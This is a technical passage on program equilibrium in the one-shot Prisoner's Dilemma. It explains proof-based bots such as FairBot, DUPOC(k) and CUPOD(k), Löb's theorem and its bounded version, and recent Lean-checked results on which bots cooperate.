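The second assumption keeps the search finite, because the number of a common ancestor cannot exceed the smaller of the two programs' numbers. The third ensures that if x is kin to y and y is kin to z, then x is kin to z. Kin therefore accept the same opponents, including each other, so the test is sound. A family is generally infinite, so this program cooperates with far more opponents than CliqueBot.

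Separate families still reject each other. Nakayama asks whether a program could cooperate with kin-recognition players from every family, and concludes that no algorithm can identify them all. He cites Rice's theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply directly, because whether a program is a kin-recognition player depends on its text as well as its behaviour. His conclusion still follows from the halting problem, since a program that first runs a machine M on an input w and then applies the kinship test is a kin-recognition player only if M halts on w.

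### Accepting any program with the same behaviour

Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish a program's text from its meaning, which is the function it computes from texts to actions. They consider a program that cooperates if its opponent's meaning equals its own. Differences in layout, language and method would then not matter. The test would also be sound, because if program X accepts opponent Y, then Y does to X what X would do to its own copy, which is to cooperate.

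No algorithm can decide whether a program behaves the same as X, because this is a property of the program's behaviour and Rice's theorem applies. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore call the comparison unrealistic. Admitting only programs that halt doesn't help, because trial runs cannot rule out a difference that appears only against opponents longer than those tried.

Even a perfect test of sameness would reject some programs that cooperate with X. These include CooperateBot and any program that treats X just as X treats itself but acts differently towards some third program that nobody has submitted. X's choice of move needs to depend only on what its opponent will do in the present match, and later designs use proofs about that match to let differently written programs cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tried a looser approach, which accepts similar text, with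 programs written by language models.

### Agreeing on the text beforehand

The objections to CliqueBot matter less when players can agree on a text in advance. Comparing texts is easy to program, takes at most about one step per character, and requires no understanding of the opponent, so it is straightforward even for files of neural network weights. By contrast, LaVictoire and colleagues concede that programs that search for proofs may take impractically long to run, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

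The agreement doesn't have to be binding. If each player expects the other to submit the agreed text, neither can gain by submitting anything else. A player who suspects that the other will break the agreement has little reason to switch to DefectBot, because CliqueBot already defects against every other text. Switching would help only against an opponent that is more likely to cooperate with DefectBot than with CliqueBot.

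The players need some way to agree on the exact text, down to the spacing. Tennenholtz assumes they share a programming language, and a tournament organiser could go further and publish a standard file for anyone to submit. Without such a file or a chance to talk, the players can choose from an unlimited number of CliqueBots, each in equilibrium with its own copy, and the rules of the game give them no reason to choose the same one.

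## Defecting unless cooperation is proved

A program can cooperate with opponents it has never seen if it tests what they will do in the match rather than how they are written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if no such proof exists. The test is sound, and two differently written FairBots cooperate with each other, although most people expect them to defect. But DUPOC(k), the version with a limited search, defects against every cooperator whose cooperation can't be proved within that limit.

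### The two programs and their soundness

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as follows:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if some proof shows that opponent(FairBot) = C:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, which can make statements about programs because it can encode them as numbers. If FairBot ran as an ordinary program and no proof existed, it would go on checking longer and longer strings forever. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating it as a formula that is simply true or false. DUPOC(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is a total program that Critch and colleagues wrote along the same lines:

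```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    for each string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a proof that opponent(DUPOC(k)) = C:
            play C and stop
    play D
```

Checking whether a string is a proof is mechanical, because every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The limit k counts characters rather than lines, because a line can be any length. The two players can use different programming languages, because arithmetic can describe any computation.

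If the proof system proves only true statements, an opponent that is proved to cooperate does cooperate, so both tests are sound for every value of k.

The argument needs axioms that are true, not just consistent. Suppose a FairBot used Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic contains a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this system is consistent if Peano Arithmetic is. Let the opponent be the formula "Peano Arithmetic contains a contradiction", which counts as cooperating if it is true and defecting if it is false. The formula is false, so the opponent defects. But this FairBot can prove from its extra axiom that the opponent cooperates, so it would cooperate and earn −1.

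DefectBot never cooperates, so no proof shows that it does, and DUPOC(k) defects against it at every budget k. The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is short, so DUPOC(k) cooperates with it once k is large enough. A billion characters, or around 200,000 pages by Critch and colleagues' estimate, is plenty for a proof about a program this simple.

### What people expect when DUPOC meets its copy

When DUPOC(k) plays its own copy, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what would happen, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the search would find no proof and DUPOC(k) would defect. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, who all at first either guessed defection or gave an invalid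 argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because that would be better.

The usual argument that two copies of this program will defect against each other is that a proof of cooperation would have to be infinitely long. It would have to show that one copy finds a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on.

When the program plays a copy of itself, either both cooperate or both defect. The programs are deterministic and always halt, so only one of these outcomes can happen, but both seem consistent. If a short proof of cooperation exists, both copies find it and cooperate, as proved. If none exists, both defect, so there was no cooperation to prove.

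### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem that settles the question in 1955. Let S be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let p be a statement in its language. Write □p for the statement "p has a proof in S", which S can express because it can encode proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

if S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

If S is consistent, it can't prove □p → p for every p, even though a proof of p ought to make p true. When p is "0 = 1", □p → p means that S has no proof of 0 = 1, or in other words that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

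The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □. If S proves a statement, S also proves that the statement has a proof. S can verify that a proof of "p implies q" and a proof of p combine into a proof of q. And S can verify that if p has a proof, then □p has one too. Now suppose S proves □p → p:

1. By the diagonal lemma, some statement Ψ is equivalent, provably in S, to "if Ψ has a proof, then p", or □Ψ → p.
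2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → p has a proof as well, because it is equivalent to Ψ.
3. □Ψ also has a proof, by the last of the three facts. Combining the two gives a proof of p. So S proves □Ψ → □p.
4. Since S proves □p → p, it also proves □Ψ → p.
5. This is the statement equivalent to Ψ, so S proves Ψ.
6. S therefore proves □Ψ, and with step 4 it proves p.

The statement Ψ replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs by referring to its own provability. Critch and colleagues compare the result to a self-fulfilling prophecy. They find it hard to relate Ψ's role to the players, and conjecture that there is a more direct argument in which a proof of cooperation refers to itself as a whole. The argument would be that this text proves cooperation, so cooperation has a proof, and therefore the players cooperate.

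### Two differently written FairBots

Two exact copies make the same move, so Löb's theorem gives the answer in one step. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't assume the moves are the same, based on an unpublished proof by Vladimir Slepnev. Call the programs FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Peano Arithmetic proves each line below.

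| | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each program cooperates if a proof shows that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Follows from line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 3 and 2 together |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

FairBot₁ cooperates because line 5 contains a proof of B, and FairBot₂ cooperates because line 5 contains a proof of A. Line 1 contains the only facts about the programs, and those facts hold for any two programs that cooperate when they have a proof of the other's cooperation. The programs can therefore differ in spacing, variable names or programming language.

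Line 1 also explains why the programs cooperate rather than defect. A proof of cooperation makes each program cooperate, but a proof of defection has no comparable effect. In CUPOD(k), a proof of defection triggers defection, so the same theorem leads two copies to defect.

The two FairBots can use different proof systems and still cooperate, as long as both systems prove everything that some common system proves and the five lines hold in that common system. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two systems can even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses the false axiom described above still cooperates with one that uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, although only the second FairBot is safe from defectors.

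Since two copies of FairBot cooperate and no opponent exploits either of them, they are in program equilibrium. Critch considers the objection that one copy could print D at the end without affecting the other, since the two could run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. But a program that did this would have different code, so its opponent would find no proof that it cooperates and would defect.

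### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

DUPOC(k) ignores proofs longer than k characters, so it needs a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Critch proved one. Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem says:

if S proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k above some k₁, and f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k, then for some threshold k₂, S proves p(k) for every k above k₂.

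For DUPOC(k), let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This implication is provable in S from the code. By the theorem, two copies therefore cooperate for every k above some threshold.

The logarithm comes from writing out k. The theorem gives one proof, of fixed length, that covers every k above the threshold. Turning it into a proof about a particular k only requires writing out that number, which takes about log k characters. When k is large, the resulting proof is well under k characters long.

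The argument also requires S to contain a reasonably short proof that a given proof is valid. Critch and colleagues assume that the length of this second proof is at most a constant multiple of the length of the first. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker bound for a particular system, Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions. In that system, the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first. This bound is enough because the argument applies it only to short proofs, whose length grows like a power of log k, and even the sixteenth power of such a length is far below k when k is large.

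Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a language whose core program verifies every step of a proof. The code runs to about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 establish the bound on confirming proofs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months, using definitions and statements that the researchers designed. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, and because Lean checks them, nobody has to trust the agents. An earlier Lean library covered the programs of Barasz and colleagues, but only with unlimited proofs.

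Critch extended the result to differently written programs with different budgets. Each program may search for proofs of up to k characters, plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If S can verify that each program cooperates whenever there is a proof within its budget that the other cooperates, the two cooperate once both values of k are large enough. Assuming that confirming a proof takes a constant multiple of its length, an allowance of seven times the square of the opponent's length is enough.

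The argument also holds for programs that randomize. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9 and independent choices, they both cooperate in 81% of matches. Each is exploited in 9%, so this version loses the guarantee against false acceptance.

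### CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for a weaker statement. CIMCIC(k) stands for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation":

```
CIMCIC(k)(opponent):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows that
       "if CIMCIC(k)(opponent) = C, then opponent(CIMCIC(k)) = C":
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

This test is sound too. If CIMCIC(k) plays C, it has proved the implication, so the implication is true. Its condition is also true, because CIMCIC(k) played C. The opponent therefore plays C.

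An implication in logic also counts as true when its condition is false, so a short enough proof in S that CIMCIC(k) will defect would let CIMCIC(k) prove the implication and cooperate. S would then have proved a false statement. If S proves only true statements, therefore, no proof that short exists.

The weaker statement can be much easier to prove. Suppose the opponent runs CIMCIC(k) on the opponent's own code and copies the result. It follows directly from that code that if CIMCIC(k) cooperates, the opponent will too. If the opponent copies DUPOC(k) in the same way, DUPOC(k) has to prove outright that the opponent cooperates, which requires Löb's theorem.

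Cooperation between two exact copies of CIMCIC(k) is even easier to prove, because both halves of the implication are the same statement. Critch and colleagues prove that for large k, CIMCIC(k) cooperates with an exact copy of itself and with DUPOC(k).

### Cooperators that DUPOC(k) rejects

Because its test is sound, DUPOC(k) rejects its contrary program, which therefore cooperates. A proof that the contrary program cooperates does exist, because one could write out the whole run step by step, but it must be longer than k, or DUPOC(k) would have found it. A DUPOC with a much larger budget would find this proof and accept the program, which plays C against everyone. The larger DUPOC would still reject its own contrary program.

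DUPOC(k) also rejects every other cooperator whose cooperation cannot be proved within k characters. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement has to identify the opponent. So an opponent that cannot be described within k characters fails the test whatever it does.

Slow opponents are less of a problem. No computer could finish running a program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then cooperates, but a short proof by induction shows that it will finish counting and cooperate. DUPOC(k) therefore accepts this program at a moderate budget, whereas a test that runs its opponent for a limited number of steps rejects it.

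A programmer can write a program that cooperates but that DUPOC(k) rejects, because its cooperation is hard to prove. For example, the program could apply a scrambling function to a number a billion times and cooperate if the final digit is even, and the programmer has already checked that it is. If there is no shortcut to the result, a proof has to cover the whole calculation. The programmer gains nothing by this, since the program earns −1. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in a test that rewards only easily verified cooperation.

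### Cooperation that depends on a failed search

Some programs are short and clearly written, and yet it is unknown whether DUPOC(k) accepts them. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD(k):

```
CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows that
       the opponent is exactly the program CUPOD(k):
        play D
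    else:
        play C
```

DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) are different programs, so CupodTrollBot's search for a proof that they are the same fails at every budget, and CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC(k). But to cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) needs a proof of at most k characters that this search, which also covers proofs of up to k characters, finds nothing.

We can infer that the search fails from the fact that S never proves anything false. This argument can't simply be repeated inside S, because S would have to prove that its own proofs are sound, and Löb's theorem limits when it can do that. S can still prove that this particular search fails by ruling out each of the finitely many strings, but that proof may be longer than k.

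Duclaux and colleagues use another program, AntiBot, to show that a proof that a search failed must sometimes be longer than the search's limit. AntiBot looks for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

1. Suppose such a proof exists. AntiBot finds it and plays C against its copy, so S has proved something false. This is impossible.
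2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and it plays D against its copy.
3. Suppose that whenever a search up to k characters fails, some proof of at most k characters shows what the program does as a result. Then a proof within the limit would show that AntiBot plays D. Step 1 has ruled this out.

A failed search therefore doesn't always have a short proof of its failure. But AntiBot was built to defeat such proofs, and the argument doesn't settle whether one exists for CupodTrollBot's failed search.

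### The bounded consistency problem

If S contained a contradiction about k characters long, a few more lines would prove any statement, including the false statement that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k). A proof in S that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore has to rule out contradictions of about that length. Let Con(n) be the statement that S has no contradiction of length n or less. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC(k) can prove within its budget that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then S can prove Con(n) for some n just below k, in only slightly more than k symbols.

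Whether S can do this is an open question, which they call the bounded consistency problem. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, but the length of the shortest proof is unknown. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Friedman proved that for Peano Arithmetic the length is at least n^ε, for some ε greater than 0, and Pudlák proved that it is at most a polynomial in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports closer bounds for certain theories and rules of proof, of at least about n/log² n and at most a constant multiple of n. These bounds don't answer the question about DUPOC(k), because they allow the shortest proof to have length 2n, which would be too long.

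The lower bound explains why failed searches are harder to deal with than self-cooperation. One proof of fixed length shows that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for all large k, and adapting it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. No single proof can do the same for consistency. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that if S proved Con(n) for all n at once, the proof of each case would need only about log n symbols, fewer than Friedman's bound allows.

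For each large k, the match between DUPOC(k) and CupodTrollBot has one of two outcomes:

| | DUPOC(k) | CupodTrollBot | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates fits within k | C | C | 2, 2 |
| No such proof fits within k | D | C | 3, −1 |

Duclaux and colleagues list the second outcome by convention and repeat their analysis with the first. Their twelve main programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against its own copy. They determined the results of 69 pairings, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

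CupodTrollBot is contrived, but some simple tests of an opponent's behaviour lead to the same difficulty. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and cooperates if the opponent defects there. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. DBot therefore cooperates with DUPOC(k), but DUPOC(k) can accept DBot only by proving that its own search against DefectBot fails. EBot, a more elaborate program, raises the same difficulty. If the proofs for DBot and EBot fit within k, DUPOC(k) accepts both, and CUPOD(k) is the only cooperator in the main library of eight that it still rejects.

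The difficulty depends on the relative size of the budgets. If DUPOC's budget is a high enough power of CupodTrollBot's, Pudlák's upper bound guarantees that the proof fits within it, and DUPOC cooperates. CupodTrollBot's author can bring the difficulty back by raising that bot's budget to match.

DUPOC(k) can also recognize cooperation by opponents whose searches are much shorter than k. For example, the program G from the discussion of general disposition cooperates unless it finds a proof of a contradiction in S that is no longer than its opponent's code. The code of DUPOC(k) consists of a fixed part plus about log k characters for the numeral k. The length of the proof that G cooperates is therefore at most polynomial in log k, so DUPOC(k) cooperates with G when k is large enough.

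### The cost of the search

A search through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a proof of only 50 characters could come after 10¹⁰⁰ other strings, and useful proofs are much longer. *Robust program equilibrium* raised the objection that this may make proof-based cooperation too slow to use.

Critch and colleagues reply that the programmer can choose the search order. If the first string that DUPOC(k) checks is the proof that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate, both copies find it and cooperate within a fraction of a second. The bounded version of Löb's theorem still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on the search order.

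This answers the objection for opponents that the author had in mind. A program that recognises only a few prepared proofs quickly depends somewhat on prior coordination, as CliqueBot does, although it can fall back on a longer search. For other opponents, Critch and colleagues suggest the search heuristics of proof assistants such as HOL and Coq, which help people construct formal proofs. They acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the two programs can differ.

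A better search order also speeds up only the searches that succeed. DUPOC(k) must check every string of up to k characters before it defects, even against DefectBot. It could save time by stopping as soon as it found a proof that the opponent defects, but this would complicate the argument that it cooperates with itself. S could no longer prove so simply that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, because the program might find a proof of defection first. Ruling that out requires showing that S doesn't prove both, which is again a question of consistency.

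Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of DUPOC(k) with a heuristic search could cooperate and halt on an ordinary computer. They left the experiment open, along with the question of how different the two programs could be. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to prove how the programs behave without running their searches, so their work doesn't test the conjecture.

The proofs show that two copies cooperate when k is above some threshold, but the threshold's value is unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of p can be, given a proof of □p → p that is k symbols long. A programmer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to set the budget. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, running the search at increasing values of k, and recording the smallest value at which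 they cooperate.

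## Cooperating unless defection is proved

CUPOD(k) is DUPOC(k) with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Its test is complete because it never defects against a cooperator, but an opponent can exploit it by defecting in a way that is hard to prove. Completeness doesn't ensure mutual cooperation either, since two copies with a large budget defect against each other. When CUPOD(k) meets DUPOC(k), CUPOD(k) cooperates and DUPOC(k) defects. Researchers conjectured this last result in 2022 and proved it in 2026.

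### The program and its guarantee

The name that Critch and colleagues gave the program stands for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection":

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    for each string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a proof that opponent(CUPOD(k)) = D:
            play D and stop
    play C
```

CUPOD(k) defects only after proving that the opponent defects. So if the proof system proves only true statements, CUPOD(k) never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, for any k.

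This guarantee covers cooperators whose code nobody can analyse, because a false statement has no proof. For example, it is unknown whether DUPOC(k) can prove the cooperation of DBot, which cooperates with programs that defect against DefectBot. CUPOD(k) doesn't need such a proof to cooperate. At large k it defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with it. CUPOD(k) therefore finds no proof that DBot defects, and cooperates by default. The same goes for EBot. In the main library of Duclaux and colleagues, CUPOD(k) reaches mutual cooperation with four of the eight programs: CooperateBot, DBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.

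### Defectors that the search misses

If k is small enough, even DefectBot exploits CUPOD(k). DefectBot obviously defects, but a formal proof of this takes more than 10 characters, so CUPOD(10) finds no proof, plays C and earns −1. Since 10 characters are too few for a proof about any opponent, CUPOD(10) behaves exactly like CooperateBot. CUPOD(10⁹) searches far enough to find the proof, so it defects against DefectBot and both earn 0.

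A larger budget still leaves defectors that the search misses. For example, the scrambling program that DUPOC(k) rejects can be changed to defect instead of cooperate after its billion rounds of scrambling. The proof that it defects won't fit into a billion characters, so CUPOD(10⁹) cooperates and the defector earns 3. CUPOD(10⁹) would detect a program that merely counts to 10¹⁰⁰ before defecting, because that defection has a short proof.

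An author can also get CUPOD(k) to cooperate with DefectBot without any calculation, by padding DefectBot with so much random, unused code that no description of it fits within k characters. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, no proof about the program then fits within k characters either, so CUPOD(k) finds no proof of defection and cooperates.

CUPOD(k) therefore rewards obscure code, since a defector earns 0 against it if the defection is easy to prove and 3 if it isn't. DUPOC(k) instead rewards clear code, since a cooperator earns 2 against it if the cooperation is easy to prove and −1 if it isn't.

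A program designed to defect against CUPOD(k) does not necessarily exploit it. CupodTrollBot defects only against CUPOD(k), which it identifies by a short proof. CUPOD(k) can prove that CupodTrollBot will defect, so both defect.

CUPOD(k) accepts its contrary program because the test is complete, and the contrary program defects, earning 3 while CUPOD(k) earns −1. But the contrary program has to run CUPOD(k)'s whole search before it moves, so for large k the scrambling program is the more practical way to exploit CUPOD(k).

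### Two copies of CUPOD(k)

Two copies of CUPOD(k) seem bound to cooperate, since each defects only if it finds a proof that the other will defect. The reasoning that misled most people about two copies of DUPOC(k) suggests that no such proof exists. Critch and colleagues discuss another argument for the same conclusion. One might try to work up from smaller proof budgets, as one works back through the rounds of a repeated game. But CUPOD(k) looks for proofs about CUPOD(k), so knowing what versions with smaller budgets do doesn't help. If the problem is therefore too hard for any short proof to settle, both copies cooperate by default.

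Both arguments give the wrong answer when k is large. A proof of length at most k that CUPOD(k) defects against its copy would make both copies defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists for every k above some threshold, so both copies find it and defect. Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate for the same reason.

| | k too small for any proof | k above the threshold |
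|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of DUPOC(k)** | Both defect and earn 0 | Both cooperate and earn 2 |
| **Two copies of CUPOD(k)** | Both cooperate and earn 2 | Both defect and earn 0 |

More computing power thus makes two copies of CUPOD worse off. Two copies of CUPOD(10) cooperate because neither can prove anything, but when k is large enough, both defect. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expected CUPOD(k) to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC(k), because CUPOD(k) never defects against a program that cooperates. Two copies that defect against each other also satisfy that condition.

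Changing the layout or programming language of one copy makes no difference, because the five-line argument about two differently written FairBots also works with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

The published proof of the bounded theorem contained a gap. According to Levine, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found it in July 2026 while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that month. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version for their own proof system in Lean, and used it to prove that two CUPODs defect against each other.

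Critch and colleagues argue that two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Once each can read the other's rules, a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling. They suggest that organisations consider changing their policies before opening their records to each other, so that they cooperate when they have evidence of cooperation, rather than whenever they lack evidence of defection.

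### DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k)

When the two programs meet, both guarantees exclude the same outcome. If DUPOC(k) cooperated and CUPOD(k) defected, DUPOC(k) would have accepted a defector and CUPOD(k) would have rejected a cooperator. That leaves three possibilities:

| DUPOC(k) | CUPOD(k) | What would bring this about |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | DUPOC(k) proves that CUPOD(k)'s search fails |
| D | D | CUPOD(k) proves that DUPOC(k)'s search fails |
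| D | C | Both searches fail, and both programs play their defaults |

Critch and colleagues conjectured that both searches fail when k is large but could not prove it. One would have to show that each search ends without finding a proof and that neither program can prove this about the other.

They rejected a symmetry argument that DUPOC(k) must defect. According to that argument, the two programs look like mirror images, so their moves should be opposite, and DUPOC(k) never cooperates with a defector. But the proof system may not be symmetrical, even though the programs' code is. If the system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a proof that some program outputs 0 might be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image outputs 1. For some values of k, one search would then succeed while its mirror image failed, so the moves need not be opposite.

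### The transposition proof

Duclaux and colleagues made the shortcut work by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano Arithmetic, the symbols C and D for the actions, an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which, and the same axiom with the symbols exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Their proof exchanges C and D, which they call transposition, first in proofs, then in programs, then in outcomes.

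Exchanging the two action symbols on every line of a proof in this system gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, of the same length. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain these symbols, so they stay the same. The axiom about the actions becomes its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. The rules of logic work the same way for either symbol. So a statement has a proof within k if and only if the exchanged statement does.

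Swapping C and D throughout a program, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns DUPOC(k) into CUPOD(k). DUPOC(k) plays C if it proves that its opponent plays C, and otherwise plays D. CUPOD(k) plays D if it proves that its opponent plays D, and otherwise plays C. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma are not symmetrical between C and D, but this doesn't matter because the programs never refer to payoffs.

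However, statements in arithmetic refer to programs by code numbers, which contain no action symbols to exchange. If DUPOC(k) had the code number 5,000, then "program 5,000 plays C" would become "program 5,000 plays D", which is still about DUPOC(k). Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by a recipe for building its code number. The recipe starts from the smaller of the program's own code number and its mirror image's, and fills in the actions using the two action symbols. The program and its mirror image use the symbols in opposite orders, so exchanging the symbols in the recipe for DUPOC(k) gives the recipe for CUPOD(k), and "X plays C against Y" becomes "the mirror image of X plays D against the mirror image of Y".

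A match between X and Y corresponds step by step to a match between their mirror images. Wherever X searches for a proof of some statement, its mirror image searches for a proof of the exchanged statement with the same budget. Exchanging the symbols preserves the length of proofs, so the two searches succeed or fail together. Each mirror image therefore takes the opposite action from its original.

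For DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k), this replacement only swaps the players. CUPOD(k) takes DUPOC(k)'s place, so it must play the opposite of what DUPOC(k) played. Its opponent is still DUPOC(k), so this is also its move in the original match. The two programs therefore play opposite actions. Soundness rules out DUPOC(k) cooperating while CUPOD(k) defects, so DUPOC(k) defects and earns 3, while CUPOD(k) cooperates and earns −1.

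This holds at every budget, even k = 10, and the proof uses neither Löb's theorem nor any assumption about the bounded consistency problem. It also shows that each program's search fails and that no proof of this failure is short enough for the other program to find. The moves are also reversed in matches between copies. At every k, two CUPODs do the opposite of what two DUPOCs do, so the thresholds are the same.

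The proof depends on the system's symmetry, so it doesn't settle the conjecture for systems in which proofs about C and D differ in length. It also requires equal budgets. If one program's budget is exponentially larger, that program can check every string in the other's search and so prove that the search fails. A DUPOC with the larger budget proves that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and both earn 2. A CUPOD with the larger budget proves that DUPOC(k) defects, and both earn 0. In either case, the program with the smaller budget plays its default because, by Friedman's lower bound on consistency proofs, it cannot prove that so long a search fails. Having the larger budget therefore raises CUPOD's payoff by 1 but lowers DUPOC's by 1.

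### DIMCID

Critch and colleagues also designed a program that was meant to defect only against opponents that would exploit it. DIMCID(k) stands for "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection":

```
DIMCID(k)(opponent):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows that
       "if DIMCID(k)(opponent) = C, then opponent(DIMCID(k)) = D":
        play D
    else:
        play C
```

They set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. This seems right, because CooperateBot never defects and so DIMCID's cooperation could hardly lead to defection. But an implication in logic is also true when its condition is false. If DIMCID(k) defects, the statement it is looking for is true of any opponent. Duclaux and colleagues used this to prove that DIMCID(k) defects against every program once k is large enough for that opponent:

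1. The statement that DIMCID(k) looks for is equivalent to "DIMCID(k) defects or the opponent defects".
2. Suppose a short proof shows that DIMCID(k) defects. A little more text turns it into a proof of the statement in step 1.
3. DIMCID(k) finds that proof and defects. So if its defection has a short proof, it does defect.
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, its defection does have a short proof when k is large.

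This argument does not depend on the opponent's move. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID(k) earns 3 and CooperateBot earns −1, so DIMCID(k) lacks the guarantee that CUPOD(k) has. The result also answers another question that Critch and colleagues left open. For large k, DUPOC(k) and DIMCID(k) both defect, because DUPOC(k) cannot prove that a defector cooperates.

CIMCIC(k) also searches for a proof of an implication, but it keeps its guarantee because it cooperates when it finds one, which makes the implication's condition true. DIMCID(k) defects when it finds a proof, which makes its condition false, so the proof doesn't show what the opponent will do. The true mirror image of CIMCIC(k) is DIMDID(k), "Defect If My Defection Implies Defection". Its test is complete because its condition is true whenever it defects, so the opponent must defect too.

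### CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k)

The match between CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) remains unsettled. CUPOD(k) can't defect while CIMCIC(k) cooperates, and Critch and colleagues could not rule out any of the other three outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues proved which condition leads to each of them when k is large:

| Condition | CUPOD(k) | CIMCIC(k) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC(k) proves that if it cooperates, CUPOD(k) does too | C | C | 2, 2 |
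| CIMCIC(k) finds no such proof, and CUPOD(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects | D | D | 0, 0 |
| Neither finds a proof | C | D | −1, 3 |

For both programs to cooperate, CIMCIC(k) has to prove that if it cooperates, CUPOD(k) will not find a proof that CIMCIC(k) defects. If CIMCIC(k) cooperates, such a proof would have a false conclusion, so none exists if the proof system is reliable. But CIMCIC(k) has to prove that the search fails using the proof system itself, and within the limit k.

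Mutual defection is possible only if the shortest proof that CIMCIC(k) defects has a length at or just below k. If the proof were much shorter, CIMCIC(k) could extend it to a proof that its cooperation implies its opponent's, and would then cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues tie both conditions to the bounded consistency problem, as they do for DUPOC(k) against CupodTrollBot. By convention, they list the outcome in which neither program finds a proof and CIMCIC(k) exploits CUPOD(k). CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) aren't mirror images of each other, so transposing their match gives a different one, DUPOC(k) against DIMDID(k), which is equally unsettled, and settling either match would settle both.

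## Requiring that the opponent also punishes defectors

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although it would earn 3 by defecting. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and earns the 3, because it cooperates only with opponents that both cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot. Its test is still sound, and it still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy. But programs that treat PrudentBot the way it treats CooperateBot will defect against it. Like every program of its kind, it also fails to cooperate with some opponents that are slow to commit. When its proofs have a length limit, nobody knows whether it still cooperates with its own copy.

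### Whether to exploit unconditional cooperators

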